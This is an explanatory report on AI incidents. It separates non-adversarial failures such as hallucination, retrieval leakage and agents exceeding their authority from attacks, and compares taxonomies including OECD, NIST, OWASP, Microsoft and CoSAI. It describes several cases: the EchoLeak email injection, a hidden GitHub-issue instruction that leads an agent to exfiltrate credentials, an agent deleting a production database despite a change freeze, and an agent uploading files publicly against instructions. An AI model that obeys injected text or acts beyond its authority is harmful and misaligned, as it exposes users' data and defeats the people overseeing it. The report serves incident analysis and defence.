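# AI failures without an attacker: hallucination, retrieval leakage and agents that exceed their authority

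## AI incidents, and the systems in which they arise

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence system leads to harm. Some incidents are attacks, in which someone crafts an input or tampers with a component to make the system misbehave. Others are non-adversarial failures, in which the system goes wrong without anyone trying to cause it.

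- In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that did not exist, which ChatGPT had generated, and the judge fined them.
- In 2025 Microsoft's Copilot assistant returned the contents of private code repositories, working credentials included, from a cache.
- In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes.
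- In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out a user's data, without the user clicking on the malicious content.

The non-existent decisions are hallucinations, false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. The repositories are a case of retrieval leakage, in which a search component gives someone a document they were not meant to see. The deleted database is a case of agent escalation, in which a system that can act goes beyond what the responsible person approved. The email is an attack, but it could have caused much the same harm as the repository case. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues all of these except the lawyers' brief.

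When an AI system leaks private files, whoever has to repair it needs to know whether a stranger's email or a faulty filter was responsible, because the repairs differ. The people whose files leaked may not much care which it was. Understanding why the repairs differ requires knowing roughly how the systems work.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, how likely that token is to come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model gives each candidate token i a score z_i, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

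p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T, the temperature, is a setting. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%, so a lower temperature favours the highest-scoring token. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this several hundred times for a page of prose.

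The scores depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers, often many billions of them. Developers first adjust these so that the model gives high probability to the token that came next in a very large body of text. They then train the model further towards answers that people rate well. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that users may rate an incorrect answer well because it is agreeable.

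Hallucination arises when a model chooses the next token. In the example of the lawyers' brief, a request for a decision on a point of law makes a case name likely, then a volume number, a court and a year, each consistent with what came before. No step looks the case up. The most likely continuation is often correct when the training text mentioned a real decision many times, which is why models answer so many factual questions correctly. But some continuation is still the most likely even when the training text rarely or never mentioned such a decision. Lowering the temperature does not prevent hallucination, because the most probable token may be false.

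### How a retrieval system finds passages

One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a store of documents and passes what it finds to the model along with the question.

The preparation happens in advance. Software cuts each document into chunks, typically a few paragraphs long, and a separate model, the embedding model, turns each chunk into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its developers have trained it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a question arrives, the system turns that into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

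similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the vector of the question and d is the vector of a chunk. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The system ranks the chunks and adds the text of the top few to the model's input. The model then produces its answer token by token, as before, so it can still assert something that none of those chunks supports.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor of AI incidents in the news that uses the same kind of search step, but to group news stories rather than answer questions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software finds the ten summaries on file closest to each new event by cosine similarity, and a language model then checks whether any of them belongs with the new event.

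Retrieval leakage occurs after the system ranks chunks of text and before it passes them to the model. The ranking relies on cosine similarity, which measures closeness of meaning and doesn't account for permissions. If an employee asks about a colleague's pay, the colleague's salary letter will rank high, so a permission check has to remove the chunks the employee may not see. If that check is missing, wrong or based on an old copy of the permissions, the letter goes into the input and the model answers from it. Caches can also leak documents, because a stored copy can stay available after the owner has restricted access to the original.

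A protective control can also fail without a clear leak. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a bug led Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat to summarize emails labelled confidential, even where data loss prevention (DLP) rules were in place. According to a Microsoft statement carried by the radio station WFMD, the user had written these emails, and they were in the user's own Drafts and Sent Items folders. The bug bypassed the label, but it is much less clear that it showed anyone a document meant for somebody else.

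### How an agent acts

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account, over several steps. Around the model sits what engineers call scaffolding, ordinary code that prepares the model's input and carries out its requests. The two work in a loop:

1. The scaffolding assembles the input: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's task, a description of the available tools, and a record of everything so far.
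2. The model produces text, which is either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a certain command.
3. The scaffolding runs the command with whatever credentials the agent holds.
4. The scaffolding adds the result to the record, and the loop returns to step 1.

A model generates a tool request token by token, like any other text, and the request becomes an act only at step 3. An agent's permissions and its authority therefore limit what it does in different ways. Its permissions are what its credentials technically allow, and other software enforces them whatever the model outputs. Its authority is what the responsible person has actually approved, and often this exists only as a sentence in the input, which makes a forbidden request less likely but not impossible.

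Agent escalation occurs when the model makes a request beyond its authority at step 2 and nothing stops the request at step 3. The Replit agent had the permissions to delete the database but had been told repeatedly not to make changes. Kumar and colleagues note that it issued several consequential commands without anyone approving each one. In a similar case in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, a group of OpenAI's agents was told to complete a workbook using only local files. The agents had trouble sharing files with one another, and one uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link.

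Failures can also start at step 4, because the model works only from the results that the scaffolding passes on. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not receive all the error messages. They also imagine a customer-service agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but reaches a limit on lookups and gives generic advice instead. Neither case involves an attacker, and the final output alone would not reveal the cause in either.

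### Prompt injection

People usually compare these failures with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. The attack is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the system, and indirect when the instructions are in a document, email or web page that the system later fetches.

The attack is possible because the system prompt, the user's question, the retrieved passages and the tool results all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where each part begins and train models to give the system prompt priority over a web page. These measures can make the attack less likely to succeed, but they do not create a hard barrier between text the model should obey and text it should only read.

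In the Copilot email attack, which its discoverers named EchoLeak, the attacker sends an email containing instructions for the assistant to send out private data. When the user later asks Copilot a question, the assistant automatically retrieves the email while answering, and the instructions become part of the model's input. The user never has to click on the email.

Injected text arrives through retrieved passages and tool results, where a retrieval system or an agent can also go wrong without an attacker. This overlap makes the two kinds of failure useful to compare but hard to tell apart afterwards. An agent that has sent a customer's details to a third party may have read a hostile web page or misunderstood the task, and finding out which requires a record of its input. Ezell and colleagues say that public incident databases usually lack this sort of record because it may contain sensitive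 information that developers do not volunteer.

### Incident, hazard, near miss, vulnerability

The most widely shared definitions come from the OECD. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four harms:

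- (a) injury to people or damage to their health;
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) human rights violations, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, labour rights and intellectual property;
- (d) damage to property, to communities or to the environment.

The categories are broader than they appear. Psychological harm falls under (a), misinformation and damage to an individual's reputation fall under (c), and financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation count as harm to property under (d). The Replit deletion therefore fits easily. The lawyers' brief also fits, mainly because a fine is a financial loss and because "indirectly" covers harm that occurs when a person acts on a model's output.

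The OECD's definition of an AI incident does not depend on intent. It counts misuse as "use", whether intentional or not, so an attack and an accident with the same result are both incidents. Anyone who wants to separate them has to add to the definition.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to any of the same four harms. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have ended in an incident, and standing conditions, such as a flaw in a system's design or in the setting where it operates. Perset and Aranda define a serious incident as one that causes death, serious harm to health, or comparably grave harm of the other three kinds. They define a disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a plain-language companion to the definitions, lists scale, reversibility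 and the potential to recur as measures of harm besides severity, and notes that some harms are hard to quantify.

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit. It can exist for years without anything happening. The OECD's definition of a hazard covers circumstances as well as events, so a serious vulnerability in a deployed AI system could reasonably count as a hazard.

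The 2024 definitions still seem to be current. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats them and sets out 29 criteria for reporting, and the OECD's monitor uses them to classify news. However, they are not binding. The OECD left each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to address, and some collections also call near misses "incidents".

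### Realized harm and demonstrated capability

Kumar and colleagues distinguish realized harm from demonstrated capability, a distinction that resembles the one between incident and hazard but serves a different purpose. Harm is realized when a real party has suffered a real consequence. A capability is demonstrated when someone has shown that the consequence could be brought about, even on a live commercial product. The Replit deletion is realized harm. EchoLeak is a demonstrated capability because no one has documented harm to a customer, although a paper about it has "real-world" in its title. Data theft can go unnoticed, however, so the absence of a documented victim does not prove that there was none.

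Whether an event caused realized harm is a separate question from whether it was an attack or an accident. An attack can fail, and an agent's mistake can cause no harm because somebody had a backup. Even research can cause realized harm. In one demonstration that Kumar and colleagues list, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented to it. How an event came to light doesn't determine whether the harm was realized either. The Copilot repository case became public through responsible disclosure, the usual channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but it still counts as realized because private contents and live credentials had leaked.

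### The public collections

Five collections supply most of the material for public discussion of AI incidents.

- The AI Incident Database, from the Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes harms and near harms from deployed AI systems after human review. Its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed an incident numbered 1697 in September 2026.
- The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is an automated monitor of media reports, which the OECD still labels a beta version and does not treat as its official view.
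- AIAAIC is a repository that its curators compile by hand from public sources, covering controversies as well as incidents across AI, algorithms and automation.
- The MIT AI Incident Tracker collects no incidents of its own; as MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page explains, it runs a language model over the AI Incident Database's reports to classify them and rate their severity.
- The Agent Incident Registry, the work of Kumar and colleagues, holds 487 records of agent-related events and vulnerabilities, each with a source and a supporting quotation.

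These five collections are not independent of one another. The MIT tracker depends on what the AI Incident Database includes and omits, and Kumar and colleagues searched existing incident databases, among other channels, for their own records. When two of the collections report the same incident, both may be relying on the same newspaper article.

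## Why and how classification schemes separate failures from attacks

Most schemes that separate attacks from accidents use some version of the same criterion, which is whether someone meant the system to go wrong. Computer engineers used it long before ChatGPT, when they had to deal with worn-out circuits and programming mistakes as well as intruders.

### Malicious and non-malicious faults

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms for the ways a computer system can go wrong. A failure occurs when the system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause, or presumed cause, of the error. If an AI assistant tells an employee what a colleague earns, the failure is the answer, the error is the presence of the colleague's salary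 letter among the passages retrieved for the model, and the fault may be a wrong entry in a permissions table.

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether the fault arose during development or use and whether it lies in hardware or software. Each viewpoint offers two options, which gives 256 combinations, and they consider 31 of these likely. One viewpoint is the objective of the person responsible. A fault is malicious if somebody introduces it to harm the system, whether by interrupting its service, reaching confidential information or improperly altering the system. Any other fault that people cause is non-malicious.

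Intent is a separate viewpoint that applies only to non-malicious faults. It distinguishes mistakes, which people are not aware of making, from bad decisions, which are deliberate. An engineer who removes a slow permission check to speed up a search introduces a deliberate fault without malice. Such faults in development generally come from trade-offs over performance, ease of use or cost. Later schemes often use "intentional" where Avižienis and colleagues use "malicious". The engineer's fault doesn't fit well under either "intentional" or "unintentional", because she intended the change but not the leak it caused.

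Failures without an attacker divide further into accidents and incompetence, and when people lose money or get hurt, a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide which it was.

The classification was meant to bring together reliability engineers and security specialists. Reliability engineers had concentrated on non-malicious faults but came to see that these were only part of the problem, while security specialists, who had concentrated on confidentiality, realized that they also needed to keep systems correct and running. The resulting scheme covers both malicious and non-malicious faults and treats malice as one of several attributes of a fault.

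### The division in machine learning

In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society applied a similar division to systems that learn from data. More than 200 papers on attacks against such systems had appeared in two years. Microsoft announced the taxonomy in *Solving the challenge of securing AI and machine learning systems*, which says it was meant to fix inconsistent vocabulary across papers.

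In this taxonomy, an intentional failure is one that an active adversary causes to achieve a goal, such as making a model misclassify an image, inferring private training data or stealing the algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The taxonomy lists eleven attacks and six unintentional failures.

The scheme records whether each attack compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, and whether the attacker breaks a traditional rule of access. In seven of the eleven attacks, the attacker breaks no such rule and only sends queries, as any legitimate user might. Whether somebody had permission to use the system is therefore a poor test of whether they attacked it.

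The six unintentional failures are:

- reward hacking, in which a system exploits a gap between the stated reward and the intended one;
- side effects, in which a system damages its surroundings while pursuing its goal;
- distributional shift, in which conditions differ from those in testing;
- natural adversarial examples, which are inputs that mislead the model although nobody doctored them;
- common corruptions, such as blurred or tilted images;
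- incomplete testing under realistic conditions.

The example of a side effect is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. An agent that deletes a database while trying to finish a programming task fails in a similar way. Invented court decisions are harder to place because none of the six entries describes a false statement, although "formally correct" is a fair description of a properly formatted citation to a case that does not exist.

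The taxonomy has no category for leaks without an attacker. It puts all six unintentional failures under "safety of the system" and mentions confidentiality only in connection with attacks. Avižienis and colleagues had defined confidentiality as the absence of unauthorized disclosure, whoever causes it. The taxonomy probably omits such leaks because the systems of 2019 were mostly image classifiers and game-playing programs, which did not search anyone's private files.

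*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adopted the division between failures and attacks nearly unchanged, citing the 2019 taxonomy. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine learning governance, sorts first by kind of risk and then by cause. This gives accidental leaks a place in the scheme, so a model that memorizes credit card numbers by accident appears beside membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular record was in the training data.

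### The argument for keeping the records apart

The case for separating attacks from other failures usually runs along these lines:

1. The causes differ. An attacker goes looking for a flaw, whereas in a non-adversarial failure ordinary use runs into one.
2. The evidence therefore differs. After an attack, investigators look for the hostile item, such as a crafted prompt or a poisoned document. After an accidental leak that search finds nothing, and the useful evidence is a list of the documents the system retrieved, set against the reader's access rights.
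3. So do the remedies. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, includes emergency prompt filters and the blocking of users and internet addresses among its short-term measures. Neither helps when nobody hostile is involved and the problem is a wrong permission.
4. Responsibility differs too. An attacker carries part of the blame for an attack. Without one, it falls on whoever built, configured or used the system.
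5. Testing one kind of failure tells you little about the other.
6. Records should therefore show which kind of failure each incident was.

Measuring accidents requires a sample of normal use, while measuring exposure to attack requires a capable opponent who searches for weak points. Suppose that one ordinary question in a million makes an assistant leak a document. A tester who tries 10,000 randomly chosen ordinary questions will see no leak with probability (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. But if users ask ten million questions a day, they will cause about ten leaks a day. An attacker who discovers one of the dangerous questions can send it as often as they like, so the one-in-a-million rate doesn't limit the damage an attack can do. Similarly, if we find that skilled attackers succeed in 30% of attempts, we still don't know how often an accountant with an ordinary query will see the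 wrong file.

People who focus on attacks can overlook failures that involve no attacker. Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues relay an argument that a stop sign knocked down by the wind is a more realistic problem for a vision system than one an attacker has subtly altered. Defenders often make the algorithm robust against the altered sign and forget about the missing one.

The steps are good reasons to record the cause of every incident, but not to put attacks and accidents in different databases run by different people. Both the 2004 and the 2019 taxonomies separate the two within one document, and a company that uses only one assistant will want to see everything that went wrong with it. Steps 2 to 4 also have exceptions, and critics of the division cite three main ones.

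### One weakness can serve both

The same weakness often allows both attacks and accidents. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented but realistic incident. A developer asks a coding agent to summarize recent issues (bug reports and requests) from the code-hosting site GitHub and update a project's documentation. One issue contains instructions hidden in a code comment. The agent has all of the developer's access to files and the network, so it reads the developer's cloud credentials and sends them out in a web request. Nobody notices for days, because the logs show only normal-looking tool calls.

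A conventional attack taxonomy would classify this as indirect prompt injection, and the natural remedies would be input filters and a model trained to resist hidden instructions. Chen and colleagues consider that diagnosis correct but incomplete. They find three engineering failures behind the theft:

- Specification: no declaration of the agent's capabilities confined it to the project's folder.
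- Deployment: somebody installed the tool server without checking its origin or reviewing what it declared it could do.
- Operations: the logs recorded each tool call but kept nothing that connected the reading of the credentials with the outgoing request.

The specification failure supports the objection well, because it would matter just as much without the hostile GitHub issue. An agent with the same access could misread its task and paste the credentials into the documentation. The deployment failure supports it less well, because the hostile text came from GitHub and a properly signed tool would also have sent the credentials. However, a reviewer might have asked why a documentation task needed outgoing web requests.

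Even if restricting the agent to one folder would have prevented both the theft and the blunder, the two have different causes, which is a reason to classify them separately. In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues distinguished an attack from the weakness that lets it succeed. An exploit, the software an intruder uses, is a malicious fault from outside the system. The vulnerability it exploits is typically a non-malicious fault inside, such as a missing check on the length of an input. The outside fault usually cannot succeed without the inside one. They compared an intrusion to a physical disturbance that gets into a device because the device lacks shielding.

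An incident record therefore needs two entries, one for the trigger of the failure and one for the weakness that allowed it. In the credential theft, the trigger was malicious and the weakness was excessive access. If the agent had pasted the credentials into the documentation by mistake, the trigger would have been accidental but the weakness would have been the same. An engineer measuring the damage done by excessive access can include both incidents, while a security team measuring how often attackers plant instructions in GitHub issues can count only the theft. The objection applies to any scheme that gives each incident a single label, but it does not invalidate the distinction between attack and accident.

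Single labels are common, however, and tend to mix triggers with weaknesses. Chen and colleagues themselves list nine classes of failure and acknowledge that one incident may belong to several. Indirect prompt injection requires an attacker, but instruction confusion can occur without one, when ambiguous or conflicting instructions lead the model to break a rule. Governance failure, which includes weak means of withdrawing permissions, is a standing condition that could contribute to either.

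In practice, research on attacks may leave the shared weakness unmeasured. Chen and colleagues examined ten benchmarks for agent security, which mostly measure how often attacks succeed. None measures how often an agent's use of tools goes beyond its declared scope. Their review covered 50 papers, 37 of them preprints, and left out work on hallucination without security implications. One analyst coded the papers alone. The review is a reasonable guide to agent security research, but it could easily have missed relevant tests from people who study reliability.

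### Reports often leave the cause open

Separating failures from attacks is of little use if nobody can tell which one an incident is. Japan's AI Safety Institute says in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) that this is difficult because a model, its data and the outside services it calls depend on one another, and the same input may not produce the same behaviour twice. Responders often detect an AI incident as an ordinary cybersecurity incident and only later find that the AI system was involved. If a retrieval system records only questions and answers, responders may be unable to distinguish contaminated documents from a faulty outside service or a hallucination.

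One of the Institute's hypothetical scenarios shows how an investigation can stall. A manufacturer's planning agent reads an external report and orders a shipment nobody authorized. The model's developer insists that the model is normal, and the company that supplied the system says only that it received an unexpected command. The manufacturer learns nothing more. The Institute tells readers that the report contained a prompt injection, but the people in the scenario have no way to find out. In the scenario's title, even the Institute calls the incident a "misoperation" of the agent, which sounds like an accident.

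However, classifying an incident does not require knowing anyone's state of mind. An attack usually leaves evidence, such as crafted text or an altered file, that investigators can use to classify the incident even if they don't know who the attacker was. In the Institute's better version of the same night, software examines the agent's logs, finds the abnormal command in the report and blocks the shipment.

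One hidden instruction is good evidence of an attack, but ruling out an attack requires a record complete enough to show that the model read no hidden instructions. "No attacker found" would often be a more accurate label than "no attacker". Avižienis and colleagues allow for this doubt by defining a fault to include causes that investigators have only hypothesized.

Records also need a value for "unknown", and any calculation based on them has to account for the unknown cases. If 20 of 100 incidents are known attacks, 50 are known accidents and 30 are unexplained, the share of attacks could be anything from 20% to 50%. Dropping the unexplained cases would give 20 out of 70, or about 29%, which is only right if attacks are as common among the unexplained cases as among the explained ones. There is no particular reason to expect that, because competent attackers try not to leave traces.

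### The victim suffers the same harm

People whose files have leaked may not care what caused the leak, and data protection law largely applies regardless of the cause. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to its unauthorised disclosure or access. An organisation that discovers a breach generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, and the deadline is the same with or without an attacker.

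The salary letter therefore counts as a personal data breach if a security failure exposed it to the wrong employee. An agent's accidental deletion of a customer database would also count if the database held personal data. The invented court decisions would not count, because nobody lost, altered or disclosed any personal data.

The AI Safety Institute reproduces a 2014 US statute's definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers events that, without lawful authority, jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, as well as violations of security policy. An accidental leak can meet this definition, so the legal term is not limited to attacks, although people often use it that way in conversation.

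California's SB 53, a 2025 law for developers of the most advanced AI models, takes a different approach. It defines a "critical safety incident" by listing four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (its parameters), or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from the materialization of a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
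- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53, like the GDPR, covers both attacks and failures without an attacker. Its entry on weights mainly describes an attack, while its entries on loss of control and deception can apply without an outside attacker. But SB 53 includes the cause in its descriptions in a way the GDPR does not, and its thresholds are far higher. A leaked salary letter is a breach under the GDPR but falls far short of a critical safety incident under SB 53, and the deletion of a company's database would normally fall outside SB 53 as well.

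These laws show that the cause of an incident should not decide whether the people affected hear about it. The cause still matters, because the person who repairs the system needs different information from the person who notifies the victims. The harm can also differ with the cause. Someone who steals a thousand medical records presumably has a use for them, while an employee who stumbles on one salary letter may close it and report the problem. The GDPR requires an organisation to inform the people affected when the risk to them is high, and theft is a good reason to think that it is.

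### Where current schemes put a leak with no attacker

An example helps show how current schemes differ. Suppose a personnel officer saves a salary letter in a folder that the company's assistant indexes. An employee asks an ordinary question about pay, and the assistant answers from the letter. This case adapts an AI Safety Institute example in which a retrieval dataset accidentally contains personal information.

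Several organisations maintain schemes that might cover AI failures without an attacker. MIT's AI Risk Repository includes a causal taxonomy that classifies risks by the entity that causes them, the intent behind them and their timing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, and a separate profile of generative AI risks, AI 600-1. OWASP, a software security non-profit, has separate top-ten lists for language model applications and agents. Microsoft published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025 and added seven types of failure in June 2026, which are described in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

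None of these organisations has classified this particular leak, so the placements below are inferences from the wording of each scheme.

| Scheme | How it divides the field | Where the salary letter goes |
|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues, 2004 | Malicious or non-malicious, among eight attributes | Non-malicious fault, with a loss of confidentiality |
| Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019 | Active adversary or none | No place |
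| MIT causal taxonomy | Entity, intent and timing | Human or AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacks only | No place |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Twelve risks, whatever the cause | Data privacy |
| OWASP, language models | Ten risks, some with no attacker | Sensitive information disclosure, or vector and embedding weaknesses |
| OWASP, agents | Ten risks, mostly involving an attacker | No clear place |
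| Microsoft, 2025 | Security or safety, by type of impact | Security |
| Microsoft, 2026 additions | Seven further types of failure | None of the seven |
| CoSAI, summary | Four broad headings | Perhaps "unexpected/harmful outputs" |
| CoSAI, detailed list | Attack vector and area of impact | Data leakage, on a generous reading |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Malfunctions |

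NIST's two publications treat failures without an attacker differently. AI 100-2 organises attacks by criteria such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, none of which exist when there is no attacker. AI 600-1 includes confabulation, NIST's word for hallucination, and data privacy, which covers leakage whatever its cause. It also has an entry on information security, so it covers both accidents and attacks.

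OWASP's list for language models deliberately covers both failures and attacks in one entry, "excessive agency". It refers to a system with more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, which can then do damage when the model produces a bad output, whether from a hallucination or a prompt injection. The entry is defined by the weakness, whatever the trigger, so it fits the credential theft.

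### Intentional, secure, malicious

Some schemes use words that sound like the distinction between attack and accident but divide events differently. In MIT's causal taxonomy, for example, "intentional" describes an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether by a human or an AI system. An agent that deletes a database as a step towards completing its task could count as an AI acting intentionally, though nobody attacked anything. A person who uses an image generator to produce a fake video has also acted intentionally, but has not made the system misbehave. To pick out attacks on AI systems, a reader would have to sort the intentional human cases further.

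"Security" in Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy is another such word. The taxonomy classifies failures by their consequences. Security failures result in a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, while safety failures affect the responsible implementation of AI, often harming users or society. The salary letter is therefore a security failure even though everyone involved was honest, and a hostile prompt that makes an assistant insult its users could be a safety failure.

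The 2019 taxonomy that Microsoft helped to write connected confidentiality only with attackers. The 2025 taxonomy's definition also covers accidental leaks, so a count of "security failures" under it is not a count of attacks, though a reader who remembers the 2019 version could easily mistake it for one. The 2025 taxonomy lists hallucination as an existing failure, meaning one already known from other AI systems, which may become more likely or more damaging in an agent.

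In the International AI Safety Report, "malicious use" mainly covers people who use AI to harm others, for example through fraud or cyberattacks. EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot, does not fit this category well. The sender is malicious, but the AI system belongs to the victim, and what happens to it could equally be called a malfunction. The report's three categories suit a survey of risks to society but were not designed for sorting a single company's incidents.

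### Schemes written with an attacker in mind

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026) makes the stronger complaint that the frameworks security teams rely on assume an attacker and neglect agents that do damage while trying to complete a task. Cyera, a security company, wrote this while launching a product for the problem, so its claims need checking, including its claim that all seven failures Microsoft added in 2026 assume an attacker.

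Six of the seven do involve an adversary or a compromised component:

- supply chain compromise, in which a tampered plugin or tool description gives the agent new instructions;
- goal hijacking, in which adversarial instructions redirect the agent while appearing to belong to its task;
- trust escalation between agents, in which a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it does not have;
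- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen, for example through text too small for a person to read;
- contamination of a session, in which an adversary plants information early on to influence later steps;
- abuse of plugins and of the protocol that connects models to tools.

The seventh is disclosure of an agent's capabilities or architecture, such as the names of its tools or the structure of its system prompt. Microsoft says this can happen "on direct request" as well as through an injection. A curious employee who asks an assistant what tools it has, and gets a full answer, has not attacked it. Microsoft is concerned because the answer would help an attacker later, so Cyera is nearly right, but the accurate count is six out of seven.

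The imbalance arises because Microsoft based the update on twelve months of red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. This work mostly turns up ways to attack systems, so it is weak evidence of whether agents fail more often because of attackers or because of their own errors. Some of the findings apply to both kinds of failure. The red teams most consistently exploited the step at which a human approves the agent's actions, and one of their methods was to wear people down with requests. Users who approve everything out of habit will also approve an agent's own mistakes.

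OWASP's list for agents goes a little further towards covering accidents. According to Cyera, its entry on "rogue agents" covers behaviour that drifts without an attacker's active control, and the list catalogues the Replit deletion. Cyera fairly objects that such cases remain at the edge of a list that is mainly about adversaries. The salary letter shows a further limitation, because the assistant that disclosed it was answering a question from a document it had received and had not gone rogue in any sense.

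CoSAI's framework is less consistent. It tells people how to respond to incidents, so its categories affect what they record. Its summary lists three things under "Performance & Robustness Failures": model drift, in which accuracy declines as the data change; adversarial evasion, in which crafted inputs get past filters; and unexpected or harmful outputs. Adversarial evasion is an attack, but the other two can occur without an attacker. A team that counted incidents under this heading could not tell from the total how often attackers succeed or how often the system fails by itself.

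The detailed list that follows has five domains, from data to user interaction, which CoSAI says it arranged by attack vector and area of impact. The list defines data leakage as "unauthorized access to or exfiltration of sensitive data" and gives the example of hackers who obtain confidential medical records. "Unauthorized access" may be just broad enough to cover the employee who received the salary letter, who had no right to see it. But the employee did not seek access to anything, and a responder who relies on the example would probably conclude that the entry is about theft.

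The detailed list covers other accidents unevenly. Beside prompt injection, it has an entry for "rogue agentic AI", meaning an agent that takes unexpected actions, with the mild example of a system that closes a curtain when its user says "thanks". It includes hallucination only as "hallucination exploitation", in which somebody uses a model's inaccuracies for harmful purposes. The lawyers who filed the invented decisions were not exploiting anything, so their case would have to be classified under the summary's "unexpected/harmful outputs".

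During initial triage, responders are supposed to confirm that they have a security incident and then use the detailed list to classify it by "AI attack categories". A careful responder could therefore give the salary letter an attack category before anyone had looked for an attacker. The review after the incident is better, because CoSAI asks for the underlying cause and includes design flaws, errors in implementing security controls and operational failures as well as new attack techniques. The accidental leak fits easily among these causes, but somebody has to carry out the review and go back to correct the original entry.

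## Hallucination: invented content presented as fact

Most hallucinations begin with an honest question, which the model answers falsely in the same tone it uses for true answers. Researchers roughly agree on this but differ on what else counts. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines it as a model confidently generating an answer that isn't true. An answer that is true by luck, with no evidence behind it, can count under the first definition but not the second.

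Some researchers reserve NIST's word, "confabulation", for one kind of hallucination. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies the word to answers that a model produces without enough knowledge, and that can therefore change from one run to the next. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn.

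### Errors that look like hallucination

Suppose an airline's assistant tells a customer that she can claim a reduced fare up to 90 days after buying her ticket, when she must actually apply before she flies. This error could have at least five causes.

| Kind of error | Where the 90 days came from | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Nowhere in particular; 90 days is a common sort of deadline | Better evidence, or a model that declines to answer |
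| Copied error | A travel blog in the training text had the rule wrong | Removing or outweighing the blog |
| Outdated fact | The airline allowed 90 days until last year | Newer text |
| Lie | The system has the right rule and gives the wrong one in order to mislead | Changing what the system aims at |
| Attack | Somebody planted a false policy page for the assistant to retrieve | Removing the page and keeping its author out |

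Whether a copied error counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. It does under OpenAI's wording, because the answer is confident and untrue, even though the model did not invent it. Kalai and colleagues treat copying as a separate cause of errors, which they call "garbage in, garbage out". Attackers can also exploit hallucinations, for example by registering a software package under a name that models tend to invent.

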